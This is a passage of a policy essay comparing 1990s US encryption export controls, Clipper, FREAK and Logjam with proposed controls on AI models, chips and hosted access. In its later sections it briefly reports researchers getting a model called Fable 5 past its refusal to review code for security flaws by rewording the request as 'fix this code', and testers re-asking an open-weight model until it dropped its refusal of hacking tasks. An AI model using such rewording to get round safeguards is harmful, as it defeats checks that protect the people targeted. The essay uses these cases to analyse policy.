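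The counts had some influence in Washington. Hoffman presented the results to Congress in June 1999, three months before the White House announcement. The university's project page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the export rules. That spring, senators had proposed the PROTECT Act. A sponsor told a U.S. Senate hearing that it would let American companies export strong encryption as soon as a foreign product offered the same strength. The Commerce Committee approved the bill, but the Congressional Research Service recorded no further action.

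### Why a foreign product might make little difference

In July 1993 an administration official told a federal advisory board that critics needed to show how foreign products affected the market, not just that they existed. Walker complained that the Commerce Department asked only for proof of existence for other goods, and he suspected that officials would keep asking for more information to put off a decision. But the official had identified a real gap in the evidence, because an intelligence agency loses access to messages when its targets start using strong encryption, which may be long after it goes on sale.

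In 1996 few foreign products were convenient enough for wide use. The National Research Council reported that very few foreign companies sold encryption as part of a larger program, such as a word processor or an email system. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Most of the products on Walker's list only encrypted, so users had to buy them separately, learn how they worked and remember to use them. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign rivals had not yet filled the gap that the controls left.

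The quality of foreign products was also uncertain. TIS had brochures for all the products in its survey, but by 1996 it had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. Walker called the handful that TIS bought in 1993 "first rate" implementations of DES. The committee, which read the brochures and manuals, was less impressed. An Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. Another manual suggested that a user called Bill might choose "billbum" as a key. The NSA tested 28 foreign programs for the joint study and found some less secure than advertised, according to the press release *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996).

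The committee saw no reason to think that American security products were better on average than foreign ones. It described a magazine writer with no training in cryptography who tested eight popular American programs for the Macintosh and got into the protected files of four of them in under two hours. The flaws therefore count against the idea that anyone could easily build good encryption, but they don't show that the controls confined good encryption to the United States.

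Most buyers could not test encryption themselves, so they relied on the seller's reputation, which in the early 1990s favoured the large American companies. Businesses were reluctant to depend on free software from the internet, which came with little support and nobody to hold responsible if it failed. But by 1999, foreign companies were using the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised "long keys and no backdoors", and the Finnish company SSH listed freedom from American export rules among six reasons to buy its product.

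The export controls helped create a foreign competitor, the German company Brokat, whose product made the controls less useful. Brokat started in 1994, when Netscape's exportable browser was limited to 40-bit keys. Its software added 128-bit encryption to the American browser for the length of a banking session, so the company did not have to write a better one. By September 1998, according to an advisory panel whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. The National Research Council had been right in 1996 that foreign companies were not filling the gap the controls left, but within two years Brokat was doing so in online banking.

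### The people a control is meant to stop

Reinhold asked why drug dealers who "run private airlines, bribe judges, assassinate opponents" would hesitate to download an encryption program. Walker added that they could use pirated copies of American software, which people carried abroad in suitcases or sent by modem. The National Research Council partly agreed, because the major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable for practical purposes, and no restriction on American products could take that away.

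But many intelligence targets are less careful than a major power. Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was not encrypted, and Reinhold accepted that it "no doubt" got valuable intelligence from such messages. Evidently, people who could have found strong encryption did not always bother. A cartel's leaders might install a special program while its couriers used whatever came with their computers, so restricting encryption in ordinary software could still expose the couriers.

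The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad to a "nontrivial" degree, but it could not separate their effect from a general lack of interest in encryption. It noted that Americans seldom used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so foreigners might have neglected it even without controls.

Some opponents also thought the controls had a large effect. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign (GILC), a coalition of civil liberties groups, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption" in *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*. Controls that powerful were hardly futile in the literal sense. The complaints of futility and obstruction are compatible only if the controls obstructed ordinary users much more than the criminals and governments the United States wanted to monitor. This more limited claim fits the evidence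 better than Reinhold's.

The same distinction matters for AI. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a Just Security article written after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, predicts that export controls on open-weight models would be "porous and ineffective" because foreigners could steal the files or get them through intermediaries. But it also notes that a state such as China may already have powerful models, while smaller groups depend more on what others publish. A restriction might therefore most hinder the attackers with the fewest resources. Whether it is worthwhile would then depend on how much of the danger comes from small groups rather than states.

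Moussouris expected the controls to have little effect on attackers of either kind. On 2 July 2026, after the government had lifted them, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the controls had "inconvenienced" Chinese developers who were distilling American models, but that those developers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models the order did not cover. That is a reason to think the order was too narrow as well as to think it was futile, though extending it to every capable American model would have cut off many more defenders.

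### What the controls cost people who obeyed them

The software industry measured the damage mainly in lost sales. Walker collected examples from companies, most of which he did not name. One computer manufacturer had lost two sales in Western Europe, worth about $80 million together, because it could not export the encryption in a larger system. Industry groups and a research institute also produced totals:

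| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk because companies could not sell software with DES-strength encryption worldwide | $6 billion to $9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of encryption products at risk in the year 2000 | $3 billion to $6 billion |
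| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in the year 2000 | $30 billion to $60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Direct and indirect losses over five years | About $35 billion to $96 billion |

The range is so wide partly because people disagreed about what to count. If a bank rejects a $10 million computer system because its encryption is too weak, the manufacturer can reasonably say that it lost $10 million, although the encryption was worth only a small part of that. A manufacturer also cannot know why a foreign customer never asked it to bid. The customer may have wanted to avoid American export licences or thought the price too high. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that to grow.

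The Economic Strategy Institute's estimate is the least tied to the industry. Its lead researcher called it the first systematic estimate from outside the high-technology industry, as relayed by Gillogly in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (1998). It included indirect losses, such as the money companies wasted by avoiding cheaper computer networks that they did not think were secure. The top figure was $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also introduced key escrow, according to a news item that McCullagh circulated in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (1998). The difference implies a cost of $44 billion for key escrow alone, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that key escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year, or at most $10 billion over five years.

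Lost sales also exaggerate the cost to the country as a whole, because the workers and money behind an abandoned export can usually produce something else. In *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000), the Congressional Research Service cited estimates that all American export controls, not just those on encryption, had directly cost $500 million to $14 billion in recent years. The institute's upper figure works out at about $19 billion a year for encryption alone. One small part of the controls is unlikely to have cost more than all of them together, even allowing for the institute's broader definition of a loss.

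The controls weakened Americans' security regardless of these totals. Companies disliked maintaining separate domestic and foreign versions of a program, and about half their sales were abroad, so they often gave American customers the weaker encryption too. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but far more Americans used the version on its website, which had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, but the National Research Council expected many of them to leave it in place.

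The FBI noticed the same effect, telling the committee in December 1995 that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales inside the United States. This helped the FBI, which relied on wiretaps, but it also made secrets harder to protect from thieves. The committee also heard about a break-in at a multinational company's customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

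Moussouris writes in her July article that browsers and web services "shipped weak ciphers" in the 1990s and that attackers exploited them. She names no thefts, and the best-known attacks on 40-bit keys were public demonstrations. But the committee's evidence supports her main point that rules aimed at foreigners left Americans with weaker protection.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

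In the early 2010s, journalists and human rights groups found that European companies were selling programs that governments used to break into dissidents' computers and phones. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports connected with this kind of easily copied software, which they called "intrusion software". They defined it as software that evades a device's security and then either takes data from the device or makes one of its programs follow outside instructions. Companies would need a licence to export the tools for creating, delivering or operating such software, or the technical knowledge for developing it.

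The definition also covered routine computer security work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a small attack program to prove the flaw is real, then sends it to the manufacturer with an explanation. If the manufacturer is abroad, she has exported the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. Security companies investigating an attack exchange similar material across borders, sometimes within hours. Moussouris, who later joined the American delegation that renegotiated the text, says the original wording would have required licences for these exchanges.

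In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls in the United States. Many security companies and researchers objected, and the department did not put the draft into force. American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members, and in December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the description of the tools that needed a licence. The Commerce Department issued its own version in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

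The trade in spyware continued. Licensing could be used against a known seller, as when Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, in 2016. But by then an intruder had published the company's source code online. Israel, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, licensed NSO Group to export its Pegasus spyware, and some of NSO's government customers used it against journalists and activists. In November 2021 the United States restricted American companies from supplying NSO, a measure aimed at the company rather than its software.

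The episode strongly supports the premise that export controls burden law-abiding users, since defenders spent years seeking permission to continue their normal work. It is weaker evidence that people will always rebuild what a government restricts. The Israeli government let NSO's customers buy Pegasus, so they did not have to write it themselves. An export control can also fail because the government that issues the licences wants the sale to go ahead.

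### From export controls to staged release

Many people who reject export controls on AI would still accept other limits. Just Security recommends assessing, before each release, what the model would add to those people can already obtain. Developers could release most models openly but give only approved researchers access to one that could help design biological weapons. This form of staged release takes effect before outsiders have a copy. AI Village, which helped draft the open letter, likewise accepts in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that governments may regulate companies, and asks for a more transparent process.

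The objections to restricting Fable 5 were partly about its usefulness. Moussouris, who had read the research paper that led to the order, said the model refused when researchers asked it to review code for security problems. She said they then asked it to "fix this code" and took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris thought the model's value to defenders outweighed any risk from attackers using the technique.

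That judgement could be right even if attackers had no other model to use. But her claim that the controls did nothing to impede attackers depends on how good the alternatives were. On 14 June she wrote that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months", which implies that many of them had not yet caught up.

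## The view that delay is worth having

A supporter of controls can accept Moussouris's forecast that attackers will have an equivalent model within months but draw the opposite conclusion, because defenders can use those months to prepare. American officials made a similar argument about encryption in the 1990s. They expected it to spread eventually but wanted to slow it down.

### Why a leaky control can still work

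Most people use only the encryption that comes with their software. An agency that intercepts messages in bulk therefore loses little when a few thousand people install PGP, but a great deal when a popular email program starts encrypting by default. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) presents widespread use as the government's real concern in the Zimmermann case. It says that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat, but "20 million copies might well pose a threat". The export rules took no account of how many people used a program, so officials had to treat PGP as a munition from the first copy.

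Officials at the NSA and the FBI made similar arguments in public. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, wrote in Wired magazine in 1994 that as long as legitimate businesses used key escrow, the country could "stave off a future" in which terrorists and organised criminals planned their crimes safely over the public network. Criminals did not have to choose escrow for this to work, as long as they bought the same telephones as everyone else. FBI officials conceded that some criminals and spies would avoid products with key recovery, but hoped that such products would become the norm.

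Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency*, told a House subcommittee that companies had built encryption into tens of millions of commercial products, but that few people used it. He based this on what he called impressions from market surveys. Much of the world's traffic was still unencrypted when his successor, Barbara McNamara (1999), opposed the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act in *Statement for the Record*. She said that ending the controls at once would "accelerate the use of encryption" by adversaries who had until then communicated without it. It would also end the reviews in which the NSA learned what companies were exporting and to whom.

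A control on popular products might also slow the spread of encryption among people who never bought an American program. Encryption is useful only if the person at the other end has it too. The National Research Council compared it to the fax machine, which spread slowly until enough people owned one and then spread very fast. Keeping encryption out of popular products early on could delay its rapid spread for everybody. The committee thought the controls had also held back common standards that would have let different companies' products exchange encrypted messages.

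To keep weak defaults in place, the government had to stop people from replacing them easily. It therefore claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where the user could plug some in. Without that rule, an American company could have exported a word processor with an empty socket, and a foreign company could have supplied the encryption.

### The 1996 recommendations

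Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had clearance to see classified material. They concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without it, although outsiders could not check this. The committee thought widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. It said export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge". It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not eliminating them. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust, and officials could see the effects of each relaxation before trying the next.

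The committee wanted the government to begin by making products with 56-bit DES easy to export. In return, each company would give the government the full technical details of its product in confidence. The committee thought this would serve American intelligence better than the 40-bit limit, because foreign customers had begun to regard 40-bit keys as too weak. If they turned to foreign suppliers, they might get encryption stronger than DES from companies that had no reason to show the NSA their designs. A control that is too strict can therefore shorten the delay it is supposed to produce, as Brokat's sales of 128-bit encryption to European banks soon showed.

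The committee was less successful at predicting how long 56-bit keys would last. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could search for a key. EFF's key-search machine proved it wrong two years later. The committee had advised officials to raise the permitted strength periodically as computers improved, which would have limited the damage from a bad forecast. But the government did not allow 56-bit exports without key recovery until after EFF's demonstration.

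### Weaker products for foreigners

The products that American companies sold abroad are the clearest evidence that the controls delayed something. Netscape's international browser had export-grade keys, while the American edition could use 128-bit secret keys and its public keys were usually at least 1,024 bits.

Once officials began to allow strong encryption for online banking, Microsoft and Netscape needed a way to provide it only to banks. They built 128-bit encryption into their international browsers but left it switched off. Microsoft called its system Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape called its system International Step-Up. The browser first connected using weak encryption, and the bank's server sent back its certificate, a digital document that identifies a website. If the certificate carried a special mark, the browser negotiated the connection again with 128-bit keys. Only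 a few companies could issue certificates with this mark, and at first they could issue them only to financial institutions. A customer in Paris could use strong encryption for her bank account and weak encryption for everything else, in the same browser.

The strong encryption had therefore already left the United States, and only a check inside the browser kept people from using it. Fortify, a free program from Australia, altered the browser to use 128-bit keys with any website that supported them. The arrangement made sense only if most people would not alter their browsers.

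Lotus, which made the email and document-sharing program Notes, reached a different arrangement with the government in 1996. The international edition used 64-bit keys, but the program encrypted 24 of those bits with the NSA's public key and attached the result to the message. The NSA could recover the 24 bits with its private key and then search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which took about 16.8 million (2^24) times as much work.

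| Product used outside the United States | Secret-key bits a thief had to search | Secret-key bits the NSA had to search |
|---|---|---|
| International browser, ordinary website | 40 | 40 |
| International browser, approved bank | 128 | 128 |
| International edition of Lotus Notes | 64 | 40 |

Notes gave customers better protection from thieves than a 40-bit product did, without making the NSA's work much harder. But every customer now depended on the NSA to keep one private key secret. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but not all of its customers had understood it. In 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were using Notes. This embarrassed the Swedish government, which had not intended to give the United States access to its email.

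### How much delay the controls caused

Weak keys in American products do not show how much longer the world's messages stayed readable. Crowell and McNamara both observed that few people used encryption, but people had reasons besides export controls not to use it.

Crowell himself blamed a shortage of trusted organisations rather than the export rules. Users needed these organisations to issue keys, confirm whose they were and cancel stolen ones, and few existed in 1997. Crowell said that a good algorithm got a user "perhaps 5% of the way" to a system worth trusting. He was promoting the administration's plan for key recovery, which would have run through these organisations, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But the problem was real, because public-key encryption doesn't protect someone who has accepted an impostor's key.

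Patents were another obstacle, but mostly for Americans. MIT's American patent on RSA, which lasted until September 2000, could slow American companies in adding encryption and so delay the products they exported. It did not stop a company in Germany or Finland from using RSA at home.

Cost and difficulty affected people everywhere. Website owners had to buy a certificate, and encrypting every page took computing power they could have used for something else. Encrypted email was harder to use because users had to manage the keys. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar published an experiment in which 12 people had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP 5.0, a version that had won praise for its design. Most failed. They already had the program, so export controls could not have caused their failure.

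The years after January 2000 provide a rough test. If export controls had been the main obstacle, encryption should have spread quickly once they were gone. Microsoft and Netscape quickly stopped making separate weak versions of their browsers, and 128-bit keys soon became normal for websites that already used encryption. But most web pages still had no encryption. Google did not encrypt Gmail sessions by default until January 2010. Firefox data show that fewer than half of the pages its users loaded were encrypted until early 2017. By then Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance had given companies a new reason to encrypt, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt was giving certificates away. Most people still do not use PGP-style encrypted email.

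The controls probably kept strong keys out of ordinary browsers abroad for about five years, from the first commercial browsers with encryption until the new rules in 2000. They probably had much less to do with the slow spread of encryption to ordinary email and web pages, since it remained slow long after the rules changed. The controls may also have had some lasting effect by giving engineers less reason to build encryption into the early internet's standards, but we can't know how large that effect was.

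This makes the benefit to the NSA hard to estimate too. Five more years of weak browser keys helped only if the agency's targets sent something useful through those browsers. Many of the unencrypted messages it relied on would have stayed readable without any controls. The agency has kept secret what it learned by breaking export-grade keys.

### FREAK and Logjam

The delay did harm beyond lost exports and weaker encryption for Americans. A company with strong encryption at its head office could still lose its secrets if a thief attacked a foreign partner with weaker encryption. The controls also damaged products that the government meant to leave alone. Kerberos, a system for checking who is using a network, should have been easy to export because the rules were lenient about products that verify identity. But it could also encrypt messages, and according to the National Research Council,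 most sites that offered its source code removed all the cryptography, including the part needed to check identities.

Some of the harm appeared only in 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped most limits on key length. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods) it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s programmers added export cipher suites so that foreign browsers and American servers could communicate. Many servers still accepted them in 2015, long after any browser needed them.

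In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these leftovers. The attacker had to intercept the connection, for example by controlling a wireless network in a café. He changed the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a 512-bit public key. The browser had asked for something stronger and should have rejected that key, but CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some programs accepted it. The attacker could then factor the key, which in 2015 took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing, and read the traffic. Threatpost (2016) notes that he also needed a server that kept using the same key for some time, because otherwise the connection would end before he had factored it.

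The weakness was common. A University of Michigan team, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, scanned the internet daily for servers that accepted export-grade encryption. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. The NSA's public website was among them. Visitors were at risk only if their browsers also had the flaw, so an attacker could have read a smaller share of connections.

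Two months later researchers announced Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a secret key. The interceptor again changed the request to an export-grade one, and the server replied with 512-bit numbers. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server's signed reply did not specify which cipher suite it was for, so the browser could not tell that anyone had altered its request. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. After about a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in roughly a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. That figure can't be compared directly with the one for FREAK, which covered all sites with trusted certificates, including many obscure ones.

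The export rules were one cause among several. FREAK also depended on a programming error in the browser, Logjam depended on a badly designed protocol, and both depended on administrators who had never switched off the old cipher suites. But these mistakes could lead to a 512-bit key only because the government had made companies support keys that short.

FREAK and Logjam are evidence against weakening a product to achieve delay, rather than against delay itself. If the government had made exporters wait five years before selling strong encryption abroad, foreigners would have had less protection during those years, but nobody would have had to build a weak option into the world's web servers. Such a wait was never likely in the 1990s, because American companies wanted to sell something in the meantime and the government preferred foreigners to buy weak American encryption instead of strong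 foreign encryption. In practice, the policy worked through weakened products, so its defenders have to count the later damage against it. That damage outlasted the benefit by many years because nobody had the job of removing the weak code when the rules changed.

### Preparation time for AI

OpenAI gave the modern version of the argument when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the largest version. It acknowledged that some researchers already had the skill to reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people working on AI more time to discuss the consequences. The company presented the decision as an experiment and did not claim it could keep such models from spreading.

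The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes a more specific case about computer security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, it reports that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It describes this gap as "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models without the same safeguards.

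The qualification about safeguards matters because many closed models are already on sale to the public, so their developers are delaying only unsupervised use. AISI observes that once someone has published a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the copies or correct a safeguard that fails. When AISI's testers gave open-weight models hacking tasks, they found that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, so the testers asked again until it complied.

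The 1990s argument for tolerating leaks applies less well to AI models. The NSA benefited from the habits of millions of people, so it could keep reading most of their messages even after a few of them found PGP. But a capable model could help a single skilled group attack thousands of organisations. A control that stops nearly everyone may therefore fail to prevent much of the harm, though it could still prevent many smaller attacks by less skilled people, who tend to use whatever is easy to get.

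The NSA also benefited from delay without having to prepare for anything, because it could read a target's messages for as long as the target went without strong encryption. The committee hoped the agencies would also use the time to adjust, and they eventually found other methods. Documents that Snowden leaked describe an NSA programme that was spending about $250 million a year by 2013 on getting around commercial encryption, partly by influencing product designs. The documents do not show that the agency needed the export controls to develop these methods. Delaying an AI model also prevents some attacks while the delay lasts, but most of the benefit AISI describes depends on defenders repairing their systems. If they repair nothing, attackers will find the same weaknesses when they get the model.

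Whether a head start is long enough depends on how long the repair takes. A company can change a setting on its web server in minutes, while a hospital may take years to replace a scanner that runs on obsolete software. Five months might be ample for the company but nearly useless for the hospital. The head start also begins for defenders only when they get access to the model, not when the developer finishes training it. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, defenders cannot use it, although the developer may still warn them about what is coming. Giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing in 2026, lets them use more of the head start.

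Delay also has to do less harm than it prevents. Unlike the export cipher suites, withholding a model leaves no defect in other people's software, and the developer can end the delay by releasing the model. Withholding mainly harms defenders who do not have access, especially if attackers have found another model that is nearly as good. A developer that releases a model but trains it to refuse security work comes closer to selling export-grade encryption, because honest customers get a less useful product. But the developer can restore the ability later by changing the model on its own servers, whereas in 2015 thousands of administrators each had to switch off the export cipher suites.

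## The view that control should move to hardware, hosted access and suppliers

Some researchers want to base AI policy on the control that developers keep over models hosted on their own servers. They would restrict things that are physical, scarce or supplied by a few companies, such as the chips that train and run models and the servers that host them. A rival might then know how to build a capability but lack the means.

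The US government tried several control points of this kind for cryptography, alongside its export limits on software. It pressured researchers, designed its own encryption chip and gave telephone companies new legal duties. Some of these efforts failed within months, while others are still in force.

### The case for a different control point

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for controlling hardware. Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a seller can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count how many a company has. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. A few firms dominate the main steps in making chips, including designing them and building the machines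 that print the circuits.

Controls on AI chips could also leave most computer users unaffected. By the same paper's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip. The encryption rules of the 1990s, by contrast, affected browsers, email programs and word processors. The researchers discuss measures such as an international register of chips, a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs, and a requirement that several parties approve risky runs. They disagreed about which of these would be desirable.

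Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues for hosted models. A model's weights are both information people can copy and a tool they can use, and a developer that hosts the model can let customers use the tool without giving them the information. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what customers do with the model and stop them from altering or rebuilding it.

Shevlane thinks developers achieve much less by publishing some details and withholding others, because the knowledge needed to use a technology for good is usually enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about its offensive replies. Users could find substitutes for that code online. He is also unimpressed by the staged release of GPT-2. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including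 harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded them could modify them.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example of what Shevlane has in mind. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive cases individually. It could also watch for violations and change the rules later, which the Commerce Department could not do with a copy of PGP in Norway.

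### Research papers

In 1977 an NSA employee's unofficial warning about export law delayed the distribution of a paper on RSA encryption, though Martin Hellman still gave his conference talk. The inventors of RSA, at MIT, had offered free copies of their paper to readers of Scientific American, and thousands wrote in for it. MIT held back the copies for several months while its lawyers considered the risk, then mailed them. The paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

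The government had a stronger power over inventors who applied for patents. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asks, and disobeying could mean two years in prison. In April 1978 the office imposed such orders on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on a Seattle group led by Carl Nicolai that had designed a voice scrambler. Both men went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

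Secrecy orders reach only people who apply for an American patent, and they can come too late. In January 1987 the patent office ordered three Israeli scientists to keep secret a method of proving identity that they had already described at conferences. It soon withdrew the order. The law remains in force, but it never became a way to control academic cryptography.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the arrangement seems to have faded without anyone formally ending it.

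A 1989 case shows how easily one person could refuse to cooperate. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast ciphers for ordinary computers, and Xerox agreed not to publish it after the NSA objected. One of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who later helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Gilmore posted it on Usenet. Researchers abroad had no reason to consult the NSA at all, and by then cryptographers held regular conferences in Europe as well as California.

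Voluntary review depended on the cooperation of everyone who had seen a paper, and the NSA was dealing with researchers who advanced their careers by publishing. Such review may work better for AI companies while a few of them employ most of the people who know a method.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which moved control from papers and exports into hardware. The NSA had designed it for telephones. Two telephones would set up a shared 80-bit key, and the chip would scramble the call with a secret algorithm called Skipjack. This encryption was much stronger than the 40-bit encryption that companies could easily export, and the government planned to let them sell Clipper products abroad.

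The government would keep a way to listen in. Each chip had its own permanent key, which officials split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would hold one part and the Treasury the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could obtain both parts of the permanent key and use them to recover the call's key and decrypt the call. The chip was designed to resist tampering so that nobody could copy Skipjack and leave out the access field.

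In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way for two people to use Skipjack while giving the police a useless access field. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze's program generated false fields until the chip accepted one, which took an average of about 42 minutes on his equipment. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls, but it would have mattered less for email or stored files.

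Clipper's more basic problem was that hardly anyone wanted it. Americans could legally buy encryption without escrow, and foreign customers had no reason to give the US government their keys. The government bought several thousand AT&T telephones with the chip, but there were few other buyers. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would explore other methods for computer networks. Officials kept proposing versions of key escrow until September 1998, when they dropped key recovery as a condition for exporting 56-bit products.

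Clipper's failure is only limited evidence about controls on AI chips. Customers could get encryption without Clipper, because the chip was needed only to give the government access, whereas nobody can train a frontier AI model without a great deal of computing hardware. But adding surveillance or remote shutdown to AI chips would bring back Clipper's difficulty, because foreign buyers would have a reason to look for chips without those features.

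### Telephone carriers

Congress had more success with telephone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of October 1994 required carriers to build networks that allowed court-ordered wiretaps, and authorised $500 million to help them modify existing equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the extension the following year.

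The law has lasted more than thirty years, mainly because it applies to companies that can't easily avoid it. A carrier has cables, masts and customers in the United States, and those customers can't easily build a national telephone network of their own. The law also required much less of carriers on encryption than the FBI wanted, since a carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

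That limit became important when people started using messaging apps. In 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users, which means only the people in a conversation can read its messages. The carrier can still give investigators the traffic, but it can't decrypt the messages. Congress kept its control over the network, but some of the access it wanted from that control now depended on software running on top.

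The wiretap access required of telephone companies also created a target for hackers. In 2024 American officials reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telephone companies, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A register of AI chips or a system for shutting them down remotely would need better protection than those companies had.

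### Encryption rules since 2000

The Commerce Department never abolished export controls on encryption. Its control list still generally covers products that use secret keys longer than 56 bits or RSA keys longer than 512 bits, which now includes almost every product with serious encryption. Companies can export most of these products under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions.

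A company usually classifies its own ordinary consumer programs. Amendments in 2021 ended the annual reporting requirement for many such products. More sensitive items, such as some high-capacity network equipment, require a formal classification request, which the NSA can also review. The company generally has to wait 30 days before exporting these items to most customers. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence, as do many exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

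The rules for source code became looser too. Since 2021, people who post public encryption code have had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods neither approved by a recognised standards body nor otherwise published. A programmer who posts a normal AES program no longer has to send the government an email.

These controls have outlasted the 40-bit limit by a quarter of a century because they require much less of companies. A company fills in a form and can then sell its product. The government learns what firms are exporting, which was one of its aims in the 1990s, but it no longer keeps strong encryption from most foreign customers.

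### CoCom and machinery

The Cold War offers a much longer-lasting example of controls on physical goods. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit what the Soviet bloc could buy. It eventually had 17 members and lasted 45 years. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they also describe smuggling throughout its history and call its results mixed. Sastry is also a lead author of the compute paper.

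In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, helped the Soviet Union get computer-controlled machine tools that CoCom restricted. Norway's trade ministry listed Kongsberg's goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older, unrestricted models. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The tools made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect. The United States imposed sanctions on the suppliers.

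That was a serious failure, but its scale depended on how many machines the Soviet Union received. PGP needed to leave the United States only once because it could then be copied, whereas a smuggled machine could serve only one factory at a time and needed parts and maintenance. Galeev and Sastry describe how Soviet ministries competed for restricted computers, and how a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic committee all wanted the same IBM machine.

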